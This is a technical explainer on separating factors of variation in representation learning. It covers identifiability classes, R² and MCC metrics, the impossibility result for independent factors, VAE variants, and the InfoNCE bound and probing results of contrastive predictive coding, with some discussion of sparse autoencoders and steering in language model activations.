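# Separating factors of variation with contrastive predictive coding and VICReg, in images and in language model activations

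## What does it mean to separate factors of variation?

Representation learning trains a network to turn raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a shorter vector that later tasks can use more easily. The photograph depends on a few underlying quantities, such as which object is in front of the camera, its position, its colour and the direction of the light. Changing any one of these alters thousands of pixels. Researchers call these quantities factors of variation, or latent factors, and they call a representation disentangled when different parts of the vector encode different factors.

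Contrastive predictive coding (CPC; van den Oord et al., 2018) and VICReg (Bardes et al., 2022) both train a network without labels by comparing related pieces of data. Neither was designed to give each factor its own part of the vector, but later theory and experiments show that this happens under some conditions and cannot happen under others. Separation also matters in language models, whose internal vectors represent many concepts at once. To read or alter one concept, a researcher needs to know which part of the vector represents it and what else that part represents.

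### Factors, encoders and pairs

Most theorists assume that data are generated in two steps. First, an unobserved process draws values for the latent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d). Then a fixed but unknown function g turns them into an observation, x = g(z). For a computer-generated image, g is the rendering program. Theorists usually also require that two different settings of the factors never produce the same observation, since no method could tell such settings apart.

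An encoder f, in practice a neural network, maps the observation x to a vector f(x), the representation. The encoder receives only x, not the true factors z. Whether it has separated the factors depends on the combined map f(g(z)) from z to the representation.

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos et al., 2018) uses a toy world in which one object moves around a grid and changes hue. If we keep only the object's hue h and horizontal position p, and treat both as ordinary numbers, then z = (h, p) and the example is small enough to work through by hand.

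Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on a task built from the data themselves. The methods discussed here use positive pairs, which are two views of the same item, such as two crops of one photograph or two moments of one recording. Training pushes the encoder to give both views similar vectors. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) call the factors that stay the same across a pair content, and those that may change style. The split depends on how the pairs are made, and Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) note in *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations* that "one task's style may be another's content". For example, recolouring one of the two views makes colour part of the style, which may help a network that recognises objects but hurt one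 that tells flowers apart.

An encoder trained only to give paired inputs similar vectors can succeed by mapping every input to the same vector, which is useless. This failure is called collapse, and in a milder form many coordinates repeat one another. CPC avoids collapse with a contrastive loss, InfoNCE, which trains the encoder to distinguish an input's true partner (the positive) from unrelated items (the negatives). VICReg uses no negatives and instead penalises coordinates that vary too little across a batch or are correlated with one another.

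The word "variational" is common in this literature but does not refer to factors of variation. A variational method optimises a bound on a quantity that is too hard to compute, over a family of functions or distributions. For example, a variational autoencoder compresses data into a latent vector and reconstructs them from it, while training on a lower bound on the probability of the data. Much work on disentanglement uses modified versions of this model; *L-VAE* (2025) is a recent example. InfoNCE gives a variational lower bound on the mutual information between the two views of a pair, which is the amount that one view reveals about the other. The V in VICReg stands for variance. In Eastwood and colleagues' version of the loss, the variance term penalises any coordinate whose standard deviation across a batch falls below 1.

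A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds one vector per token, called an activation, which typically has a thousand coordinates or more. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same scheme to activations, with unknown concepts generating a text and the language model turning that text into the vector for its last token. Unlike the encoder in the image case, the language model has already been trained for another purpose, so a method that separates concepts has to start from its output. The concepts may also far outnumber the coordinates.

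### Four goals under one name

The term "disentangling" is used for at least four different goals. Higgins and colleagues observed that the field had no agreed definition of it. Researchers differed on what counts as a factor, on whether a factor should take up one coordinate or several, and on whether the axes of the representation matter at all. *L-VAE* reports six measures of disentanglement and notes that they define it differently or quantify different aspects of it.

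The weakest sense is linear readability, which means that a linear probe (a regression or simple classifier on the representation) can predict the factor from a weighted sum of the coordinates. Suppose an encoder for the toy world outputs (h + p, h − p), where h is the hue and p is the position. Half the sum of the coordinates is h and half their difference is p, so a linear probe can recover both factors exactly, even though each coordinate mixes them.

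A stricter requirement is that each factor have its own coordinate. The codes (h, p) and (−3p, 2h) meet it, but (h + p, h − p) does not. This requirement combines two conditions, that a coordinate respond to only one factor and that a factor not be spread over many coordinates. A code can meet one without the other. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the first condition held without the second in language models. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, on sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most of the resulting features responded to a single concept, but a probe generally needed about ten features before its accuracy on a concept levelled off.

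Sometimes it is enough to separate factors into blocks, with content in one group of coordinates and style in another, and let the factors within each block mix freely. Higgins and colleagues propose a definition of this kind, in which the representation splits into independent subspaces that each change under one kind of transformation and stay fixed under all the others. The definition does not prescribe the size of a subspace or its axes. Some factors cannot be split more finely. For example, turning an object by 90° about one axis and then about another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order, so the three rotations of a solid object cannot vary independently and belong in one block.

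The remaining goal is independent control, the ability to change one factor without changing the rest. In a language model this usually means steering, which is altering an activation while the model runs and observing the effect on its output. Mueller and colleagues tested whether features that respond to one concept also control only that concept, using two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They steered the feature that correlated best with each concept, then divided the effect on that concept by the summed effects on all the others. Across three types of sparse autoencoder, the average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, which means that the side effects together outweighed the intended effect. The sentences came from an artificial grammar with only four labelled concepts, so the size of the problem may differ on ordinary text, but the result still shows that a feature's correlation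 with a concept is not enough to infer that steering it will change only that concept.

One reason for such side effects is geometric. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional representation. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a step along one also moves the vector along another.

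### Recovery up to what?

A method without labels cannot learn the order in which someone lists the factors, such as hue before position, or the units used to measure them, such as centimetres. Theorems about recovering the factors therefore hold only "up to" some class of transformations. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which an encoder identifies the factors up to a class of transformations if f(g(z)) equals some member of that class applied to z. A training method is identifiable when every optimal solution has this property. Without that guarantee, two training runs can both reach the lowest possible loss and still arrange the factors differently.

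Four classes matter most for CPC and VICReg.

| Recovery up to | Form of the output | An output allowed for (h, p) | What it secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| a linear map | Az + b, with A invertible | (h + p, h + 3p) | every factor is linearly readable |
| a rotation | Qz, with Q orthogonal | ((h + p)/√2, (h − p)/√2) | the same, and distances between items survive |
| a permutation | the factors in any order, each times a non-zero constant | (−3p, 2h) | each factor has its own coordinate |
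| an invertible map within a block | any invertible function of the block's factors | (h + p³, p), if h and p form one block | the block holds all of its own factors and nothing else |

"Rotation" here includes reflection, and many papers write "affine" instead of "linear" because of the constant b in the first row. Reordering the coordinates is a special case of rotating them, and rotation is a special case of a linear map, so a theorem that recovers the factors up to reordering is stronger than one that recovers them only up to rotation. Some permutation theorems also allow each factor to be transformed by its own invertible function, for instance p³ in place of p. Each factor then still has its own coordinate, but one recovers it only approximately with a linear probe.

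The last row is the definition that von Kügelgen and colleagues call block-identifiability. It allows the content factors to be mixed and distorted in any way within the content block, as long as the change is reversible in principle and the block doesn't depend on style. None of the four definitions guarantees independent control in a language model, because they describe how the factors determine the vector, while control depends on what the later layers do with the vector after someone changes it.

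### Two scores, and a worked example

Experimenters who know the true factors, usually because they generated the data, check recovery with two scores. R², the coefficient of determination, is the share of a factor's variance that a regression on the representation can predict. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) writes it as

R² = 1 − Var(s − Reg(f(x))) / Var(s),

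where s is the factor, or block of factors, and Reg is the fitted regression. A value of 1 means perfect prediction. With a linear regression, R² tests recovery up to a linear map. With a nonlinear one it tests whether a block's information is present in any form, and the experimenter must check separately that the other factors are absent.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) tests for recovery up to a permutation. The experimenter computes the absolute correlation between every coordinate and every factor, pairs each factor with a different coordinate so that the total is as high as possible, and averages over the pairs:

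MCC = (1/d) · max over π of Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, f(x)_π(i))|,

where π runs over the possible pairings. Ordinary (Pearson) correlation suits factors that reappear merely rescaled, and rank (Spearman) correlation also credits a factor that has passed through a rising or falling curve.

Now let hue and position be independent with the same variance σ². The code (h, p) scores 1 on both measures. For the code (h + p, h − p), linear R² is also 1, since h = ½[(h + p) + (h − p)] and p = ½[(h + p) − (h − p)]. To get the correlations, note that the covariance of h + p with h is σ², while the standard deviation of h + p is √2·σ. Hence

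corr(h + p, h) = σ² / (√2·σ · σ) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

The other three correlations have the same size, so both possible pairings give an MCC of 0.71. The covariance of the two coordinates is Var(h) − Var(p) = 0, so they are uncorrelated and this code would pass a check for redundant coordinates.

Mixing also makes it harder to change one factor alone. In the example, raising the first coordinate by 2 with the second held fixed raises hue and position by 1 each. Raising both coordinates equally would change only hue, but finding that direction takes further information about the factors. The gap between the scores appears in trained networks too. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) trained encoders with a contrastive loss on artificial data with ten factors. In one setting, where nothing in the loss or the output space favoured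 particular axes, they measured a linear R² of 99.6% and an MCC of 58%.

Both scores become harder to interpret when the true factors correlate. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, trained an encoder to capture only one of three causally related factors. Its output predicted that factor with an R² of 0.998, but it also predicted the other two with R² values of 0.75 and 0.80, because the factors predict one another. Correlation can also raise the MCC of a mixed code. For hue h and position p with equal variance, the code (2h + p, h + 2p) has an MCC of 0.89 if the factors are independent and 0.99 if they correlate at 0.9. Joshi and colleagues prove that MCC generally approaches 1 for a linearly mixed code as the correlation becomes perfect. The score reaches 1 only in that limit, although Yao and colleagues present a mixed code as reaching it.

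MCC can also stay high when an encoder loses factors. In constructed tests by Joshi and colleagues, it stayed at 1.0 when an encoder kept one factor and dropped the rest, because the score covered only the factors that could be paired with an encoder output. R² averaged over all the factors fell in proportion to the number dropped. This matters for self-supervised encoders, which tend to discard style.

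Small samples can also inflate MCC, especially with activations. When a representation of pure noise had half as many coordinates as there were samples, its MCC was 0.83. The ratio of coordinates to samples is much higher for activations with 4,096 coordinates and a few hundred labelled sentences. R² on held-out data stayed near zero for noise throughout the same tests. Joshi and colleagues advise reporting a random encoder's score next to any MCC.

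## Why can factors not be recovered from independence alone?

Much of the work on unsupervised disentanglement was based on the assumption that the unknown factors are statistically independent, so that an object's hue, for example, gives no information about its position. The methods, mostly versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE), were designed to find a representation that accounts for the data and has independent coordinates.

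### The VAE and beta-VAE

A VAE consists of two networks. The encoder maps an input x to a Gaussian distribution q(z|x) instead of a single vector, with a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each latent coordinate j. The decoder reconstructs x from a random sample of that distribution. Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), averaged over the data:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

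The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second subtracts the KL divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's output lies from a fixed prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. For this encoder the divergence equals

½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1).

The KL term is zero when the encoder outputs mean 0 and variance 1 for every input, but such a code contains no information about x. Every detail that the code preserves therefore increases the KL term.

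Beta-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number β greater than 1. The reason to expect separation from this appears when the average KL term is split in two, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) do in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

Here I(x; z) is the mutual information between input and code, and q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. A larger β pushes q(z) towards the prior, whose coordinates are independent. It also limits how much information the code can hold, which might lead the network to focus on the factors that matter most for reconstruction. Some later variants, including FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, penalise total correlation, which is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent.

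### A rotation that leaves the data unchanged

Suppose that such a method succeeds completely, so that its code has independent coordinates and reproduces the data perfectly. It may still have mixed the factors. Let hue h and position p be independent standard Gaussians, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

u = (h + p)/√2, v = (h − p)/√2.

The joint density of h and p depends only on h² + p². Since

u² + v² = ½[(h + p)² + (h − p)²] = h² + p²,

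the pair (u, v) has exactly the same distribution as (h, p), and in particular u and v are independent.

Let g again be the rendering program. A second program can undo the rotation before rendering:

g′(u, v) = g((u + v)/√2, (u − v)/√2).

If u and v come from a standard Gaussian, g′ produces the same images as g with the same frequencies. In one model the factors are hue and position, while in the other each factor changes both. Any loss that depends only on the distribution of images has the same value for both models, so it cannot favour the true axes, even with more data. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) make this argument in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* and prove that the problem arises with any fixed prior over the latent factors.

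### Why non-Gaussian factors do not solve the problem

A Gaussian cloud is an especially hard case because it is round. If h and p are instead uniform between 0 and 1, their values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees stands it on one corner, and the new coordinates u and v are no longer independent, because an extreme value of u forces v towards the middle of its range. Independent component analysis (ICA) exploits this to recover independent factors from a linear mixture, up to order and scale, when at most one factor is Gaussian.

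This no longer works once the mixture may be nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, and in a journal paper the next year, that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) explain the result in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*. For any two observed variables x₁ and x₂, one can construct a function of both that is independent of x₁. A standard choice is

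r(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁),

the rank of x₂ among all cases with the same x₁. For example, take people's heights, and each person's weight percentile among people of the same height. The two numbers are independent, and together they determine the weight. By the same construction, the brightness of a single pixel could count as an independent factor of an image, a conclusion that Hyvärinen and colleagues call absurd.

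Locatello and colleagues turned this into a theorem about disentanglement. If two or more independent factors z have a probability density, then infinitely many invertible functions f give f(z) the same distribution as z while making every coordinate of f(z) depend on every factor almost everywhere (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j). They construct these functions by converting each factor to a standard Gaussian, rotating the result and converting it back.

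Suppose hue and position are uniform between 0 and 1. Hue 0.9 and position 0.5 correspond to the Gaussian values 1.28 and 0. The 45-degree rotation gives (0.91, 0.91), which converts back to the code (0.82, 0.82). If only the position changes, to 0.9, the Gaussian values are 1.28 and 1.28, the rotation gives (1.81, 0), and the code is (0.96, 0.50). Both coordinates of the code have changed although only one factor did, and over the whole dataset its coordinates are still independent and uniform.

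A representation that separates the factors in z therefore mixes those in f(z), and we cannot tell from the data which of the two generated them. The theorem covers arbitrary generators, so it does not rule out success on particular kinds of data. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a method needs inductive biases, or built-in preferences, that match how the data arose.

### Testing the VAE methods at scale

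Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to find out whether existing methods had suitable biases. They tested six methods (beta-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, AnnealedVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE) at six regularisation strengths each on seven image datasets, training every combination with 50 random seeds. All the models had the same network architecture and ten latent coordinates. The images showed simple shapes, cars, toys or rendered scenes with known factors, so the team could compute six disentanglement scores.

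On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed explained the remaining 41%. A run with a poor setting and a good seed often scored higher than a run with a good setting and a bad seed.

Researchers need the true factors to pick out the good runs with any of the six scores. The reconstruction error, the ELBO and other quantities available without labels did not predict the scores consistently. The team also chose settings by their score in one run, then compared a model trained using those settings to a randomly chosen one. With a new seed but the same dataset and score, the model with the chosen settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% with both a different dataset and a different score.

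Stronger regularisation mostly made the coordinates of random samples from the encoder less correlated. But researchers normally use the encoder's mean as the representation, and the coordinates of the mean generally became more correlated. The only exception was the version of DIP-VAE that penalises correlation in the mean directly. Representations with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples that a later classifier needed. These results come from simple, mostly synthetic images and from settings fixed in advance. Better settings may exist, but the experiment gave no way to find them without labels.

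### Why VAEs separate some factors anyway

Beta-VAE scored better than chance on some datasets, which the rotation argument alone would not predict. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traces this to an implementation detail. Rotating the latent space leaves the ELBO unchanged only if the encoder can output any Gaussian. In practice the encoder outputs one σⱼ per coordinate, so its noise always lines up with the axes, and some rotations give a lower ELBO than others.

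Their example is a linear decoder that maps two latent coordinates to three outputs:

(x, y) → (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y).

Noise in the code causes an expected squared error of 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ², where 50 and 3 are the squared lengths of the decoder's two columns. The KL term penalizes precision, which in effect fixes the product σₓσᵧ at some value c. The error is lowest when most of the noise is on y, the less influential coordinate, and is then 2√(50 · 3)·c ≈ 24.5c. If the code rotates by 45 degrees and the decoder undoes the rotation, the coefficients become 30.5 and 22.5. The two coordinates are then almost equally influential, and the lowest possible error rises to 52.4c. The minimum over all rotations is about 23.1c, which occurs when the decoder's columns are at right angles.

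Rolínek and colleagues prove a local version of this for nonlinear decoders. Near each data point, the loss is lower for codes whose coordinates change the output in perpendicular directions, much as in principal component analysis (PCA). To test the result, they gave beta-VAE an encoder with a full covariance matrix, so that the code could again be rotated without changing the loss. On dSprites, a dataset of simple two-dimensional shapes, the average disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder.

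In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) repeated this kind of test by replacing beta-VAE's encoder distribution with a more flexible one while keeping the pressure towards independence. Over ten seeds, one disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on rendered 3D scenes. If independence were what separated the factors, the flexible encoder should have scored at least as well, because it can match the independent prior more closely.

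The preference that remains depends on how strongly and in which directions each coordinate changes the pixels. It leads to the true factors only if they change the pixels in perpendicular directions and by different amounts. When two factors have perpendicular effects of equal size, every rotation of a linear decoder gives the same loss.

Simon and colleagues make the right angles into an explicit assumption about the data, namely that changing one factor always moves the observation perpendicular to the change caused by any other:

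(∂g/∂zᵢ) · (∂g/∂zⱼ) = 0 for i ≠ j.

They prove that the factors can be recovered, up to order and a separate rescaling of each, under a further technical condition on how the factors interact. The factors must also either be independent, with at most one Gaussian, or have bounded ranges in which every combination of values can occur, which allows them to be correlated. For example, a ball's position on a rectangular field can be described by horizontal and vertical coordinates or by distance and angle. Both descriptions satisfy the right-angle condition, but some combinations of distance and angle fall outside the field, so the condition on combinations selects the horizontal and vertical coordinates. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring, it would select distance and angle.

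To test the theorems, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that model a data distribution, on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Ordinary flows fitted the data well but did not recover the factors. Flows with a penalty for departing from right angles often came close to perfect recovery, even when the factors were dependent. These findings are compatible with the impossibility result, although Simon and colleagues present them as a challenge to it. The impossibility result allows any smooth generator, while their theorems exclude most smooth generators. The artificial data was built to meet the theorems' assumption, so the experiment is not evidence of how often photographs meet it.

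Quantising the code is another structural constraint. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes the standard example, the vector-quantised VAE, which replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a finite learned codebook. This limits the form and capacity of the code but does not by itself separate factors, since a single entry could stand for "red and on the left".

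### Using time or labels

Instead of restricting the generator, one can observe something besides x. Hyvärinen and colleagues add an auxiliary variable u, such as the time of a recording, the previous observation or a class label. They assume that the factors are independent once u is known:

log p(z|u) = Σᵢ qᵢ(zᵢ, u).

A small example shows how this distinguishes the true factors from a rotation of them. Suppose a recording has two equally long segments, and hue h and position p are independent Gaussians in each. In segment 1 hue has variance 4 and position has variance 1, and in segment 2 the variances are swapped. The covariance of the rotated coordinates (h + p)/√2 and (h − p)/√2 is half the difference between the variances, which is 1.5 in segment 1 and −1.5 in segment 2. These cancel over the whole recording, but a method that knows the segments can detect the correlation within each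 one and reject the rotated code. If hue and position had equal variances and only their means changed between segments, the rotated coordinates would stay independent within each segment and the ambiguity would remain.

The general theorem rules out nonlinear mixtures too, but requires u to affect the factors strongly and in varied ways. For n factors, there must be 2n + 1 values of u whose effects on the factors' distributions are sufficiently different, so ten factors need 21 values. Hyvärinen and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish true pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u has been shuffled, a task closely related to the one in CPC. The classifier must combine u with each learned feature separately and add up the results. With unlimited data and an invertible feature map, the learned features are then the true factors, each transformed by some invertible function.

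Khemakhem and colleagues applied the idea to the VAE. Their identifiable VAE (iVAE) replaces the fixed prior p(z) with a prior p(z|u) that depends on the auxiliary variable u, but still trains on the usual lower bound. If u changes the factors' distributions in enough ways, the model recovers the factors up to order and a separate transformation of each. Gaussian factors are again an exception if only their means change, in which case the model recovers them only up to a linear mixture. The proof covers only continuous observations, because Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew an extension to discrete data after finding an error.

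iVAE reached an MCC above 95% in a test on five artificial sources whose distributions changed over 40 time segments and which were mixed by a neural network. An ordinary VAE, beta-VAE and β-TCVAE failed to recover the sources. A further test showed a weakness of contrastive training in time-contrastive learning, an earlier method that trains a network to identify the segment each observation came from. When one observed variable was enough to identify the segment, the network classified accurately without separating the sources. iVAE did not have this problem.

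### Using pairs that share some factors

Pairs of observations can replace an auxiliary variable. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) consider two images that share a random subset of their factors and differ in the other k. If two images show the same hue at different positions, only p changes in the code (h, p), but both coordinates change in the rotated code. If exactly k coordinates of a code change in every pair, that is therefore evidence that its axes are the true ones.

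Their theorem assumes independent factors and a smooth, invertible generator. It requires knowing k, but not which factors changed, and it guarantees recovery of the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) had analysed more informative supervision in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, including pairs known to match in a given factor.

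The theorem also requires that, for every factor, two randomly drawn pairs can have that factor as the only one that stays the same within both pairs. With d factors, this is possible only if at least (d − 1)/2 of them change in each pair, so the guarantee does not cover very sparse changes when there are many factors. In the experiments, however, sparser changes worked better.

The practical method, Ada-GVAE, does not need k either. It encodes both images and measures the KL divergence between the two encoder outputs for each coordinate. It treats a coordinate as shared if its divergence is below a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergences. For each shared coordinate, it replaces the two distributions with an average before decoding. Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs of images and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised models on five datasets, one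 of which contained photographs of a real robot arm. The adaptive models consistently scored higher. Their reconstruction loss was also good enough to choose between runs, so this choice did not require labels. The need for labels had undermined the unsupervised methods. The pairs were still artificial, because the experimenters used the known factors to choose them.

Pairs cannot separate factors from one another if the two members of every pair share all of those factors. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) groups recordings of the same physical system that differ only in their starting conditions, and cites the theorem on pairs to argue that this identifies each of the system's factors. But the paired recordings share all of the system's factors, so a rotated code is as constant across the pair as the true one, and the theorem's condition fails whenever there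 is more than one factor. Such pairs can separate the system's factors only from the starting conditions.

CPC and VICReg also train on pairs, so the impossibility theorem does not rule out that either method can separate the factors. But a penalty on correlated coordinates cannot distinguish the factors from the rotated code, because the coordinates are uncorrelated in both. The information needed to tell them apart has to come from changes over time, from what differs within a pair, or from an assumption about how the factors act on the data.

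## How does contrastive predictive coding work, and what does it keep?

CPC gets its positive pairs from the order of the data. The network reads the past of a recording and must pick the true continuation from a set of candidates. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, tried this on speech, images, text and game-playing agents. Speech is the most useful case for studying separation because two of its factors, the speaker and the phone (speech sound), are easy to label.

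### The encoder, the context and the score

An encoder first maps each short stretch of the signal, x_t, to a vector z_t. The CPC literature uses z for this output, not for the true factors. For speech, the encoder had five convolutional layers, which took the raw sound wave as input and produced one vector for every 10 milliseconds.

A second network, the autoregressive one, reads all the vectors up to the present and summarises them in a context vector c_t. For speech this was a recurrent network with 256 outputs. For each step k into the future, a separate matrix W_k then turns the context into a prediction W_k c_t, and the score compares this prediction with the encoder's output for a candidate:

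score = exp(z_{t+k}ᵀ W_k c_t).

The speech model predicts 12 steps ahead, or 120 milliseconds. The image version cuts a picture into a 7-by-7 grid of overlapping patches and predicts the lower rows from the upper ones. After training, the matrices are no longer needed, and either z_t or c_t serves as the representation.

CPC predicts vectors that the encoder produces instead of reconstructing the signal, so the encoder can leave out whatever doesn't help to identify the continuation. A model that had to reproduce every pixel would use most of its capacity on detail, because an image may contain thousands of bits, while a label that picks one of 1,024 classes contains only 10.

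### Why predicting further ahead favours slow factors

A prediction can only use what the past and the future have in common. Neighbouring stretches of speech share almost everything, including the local shape of the sound wave. Stretches 120 milliseconds apart still share the speaker and intonation, but little of the fine detail. Van den Oord and colleagues call the properties that persist "slow features".

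To see how strong this effect can be, suppose a signal depends on two independent Gaussian factors. The correlation between consecutive values is 0.99 for the slow factor and 0.9 for the fast one. After k steps, the correlations are 0.99ᵏ and 0.9ᵏ. Two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ share −½ ln(1 − ρ²) nats of information, where a nat is about 1.44 bits.

One step ahead, the slow factor contributes 1.96 nats and the fast one 0.83. Twelve steps ahead, they contribute 0.77 and 0.04, so the fast factor's share of the total drops from 30% to 5%. At that distance, an encoder with limited capacity gains very little by keeping the fast factor.

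Phone classification accuracy depended heavily on how many steps the model was trained to predict. With two steps, a linear classifier on the model's features identified 28.5% of phones, barely more than the 27.6% for an untrained network. Accuracy rose to 57.6% with four steps, 63.6% with eight and 64.6% with twelve, then fell slightly to 63.8% with sixteen.

The layer sizes suggest why two steps were not enough. Each encoder output covers about 29 milliseconds of sound, so targets one or two steps ahead overlap with audio already in the context. The network can probably recognise these targets by matching the waveform, without learning anything about phones.

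### What the best score measures

CPC trains on the InfoNCE loss. For a given context c, the candidate set holds N items: one positive x⁺ from p(x|c), the distribution of true continuations, and N − 1 negatives from p(x), the distribution of the data as a whole. The loss is the cross-entropy for picking out the positive:

L = −E[ log( score(x⁺, c) / Σⱼ score(xⱼ, c) ) ].

To find the best possible score, suppose we knew both distributions and wanted the probability that candidate i is the positive. If it is, then xᵢ came from p(x|c) and all the others came from p(x). By Bayes' rule the probability is

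p(xᵢ|c) ∏_{l≠i} p(x_l) / Σⱼ [ p(xⱼ|c) ∏_{l≠j} p(x_l) ].

Dividing top and bottom by the product of all the p(x_l) leaves

r(xᵢ, c) / Σⱼ r(xⱼ, c), with r(x, c) = p(x|c) / p(x).

Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so the best score is proportional to the density ratio r, which is how many times as likely a candidate is in this context as in general. For example, a phone that makes up 5% of all speech but 50% of the continuations of a context has a ratio of 10. If the other three candidates have ratios of 1, 1 and 0.1, the network should give that phone a probability of 10/12.1, or 83%.

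The constant of proportionality can differ between contexts because it cancels in the fraction. The number of negatives does not affect the best score. *Self-Supervised Evolution Operator Learning for High-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses the same ratio, with a system's present state as the context, to learn the operator that describes how the system evolves.

### The bound on mutual information

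The mutual information I between context and continuation is the average of log r over true pairs. The loss gives a lower bound on it:

I ≥ log N − L.

To derive this, van den Oord and colleagues insert the best score into the loss, which gives

L = E log[ 1 + (1/r) Σ r(xⱼ, c) ],

where r is the positive's ratio and the sum runs over the negatives. A negative's ratio averages exactly 1, so they replace the sum by N − 1. The result is on average at least log(N/r), whose mean is log N − I.

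The replacement is an approximation. Because the logarithm is concave, moving the average inside it can only raise the result, and a lower bound on the raised value is not necessarily a lower bound on the loss. Song and Ermon point out this gap in *Multi-label Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2020). Poole, Ozair and colleagues, including van den Oord, had already published an exact proof in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019).

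A condensed version of that proof fits in a few lines. Let u be the positive's score divided by the average score of all N candidates, so that log N − L = E[log u]. Since log a ≤ a − 1 for any positive a,

E[log u] − I = E[log(u/r)] ≤ E[u/r] − 1.

Dividing by r reweights the true pairs to follow the distribution of unrelated pairs, so E[u/r] is the average of u when none of the candidates belongs to the context. In that case the N candidates are interchangeable and their values of u average 1 in every set, so E[u/r] = 1. The right-hand side is therefore zero, and log N − L ≤ I. The proof works for any score, not just the best one. It assumes the negatives come from the other pairs in the batch, and Song and Ermon extend it to negatives drawn separately.

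The bound, log N − L, can't exceed log N because the loss L is never negative. The positive's score is one of the terms in the sum that it is divided by, so the fraction inside the logarithm is at most 1. For N = 64, the limit is ln 64 = 4.16 nats. If the context and the continuation share 10 nats of information, the estimate is still at most 4.16, and reaching 10 would take at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, candidates.

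The mutual information in realistic data can exceed the ceiling by much more. Song and Ermon consider two 1,000-dimensional Gaussian variables whose matching coordinates have a correlation of only 0.2. These variables share about 20 nats of information, so an accurate estimate would need more than 400 million candidates.

### Speech: both factors in one vector

In their main speech experiment, van den Oord and colleagues used 100 hours of audiobook readings by 251 speakers from the LibriSpeech dataset. They trained CPC without labels, froze it, and fitted linear classifiers to the context vector c_t at single time steps.

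| Representation | Phone accuracy (41 classes) | Speaker accuracy (251 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 27.6% | 1.87% |
| MFCCs (standard hand-designed audio features) | 39.7% | 17.6% |
| CPC | 64.6% | 97.4% |
| Same network trained with labels | 74.6% | 98.5% |

A classifier with one hidden layer raised the phone accuracy to 72.5%, so the vector contains some phone information that a linear probe cannot extract. Identifying the speaker from the same 256 numbers is almost as accurate as using a network trained for that purpose. Keeping both factors makes sense, since each helps to pick out the true continuation.

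Nothing in the loss gives them separate coordinates, however. Take any invertible matrices A and B, and replace z by Az, c by Bc and each W_k by (A⁻¹)ᵀ W_k B⁻¹. Then

(Az)ᵀ (A⁻¹)ᵀ W_k B⁻¹ (Bc) = zᵀ W_k c,

so every score, and with it the loss, stays the same. A code with the speaker in one half and the phone in the other is no better than a thorough mixture of the two. The network's own nonlinearities may favour some axes, much as the noise in a VAE does, but CPC's loss does not. What a contrastive loss can recover under further assumptions is the subject of the next section.

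*SelfTICA* (2026) shows this kind of mixing in a simulated physical system whose slow modes of change are known exactly. Contrastive training found the slowest modes, but the learned features were not necessarily orthogonal or in order of speed. A linear method, time-lagged independent component analysis, then separated them into modes that closely matched the true ones.

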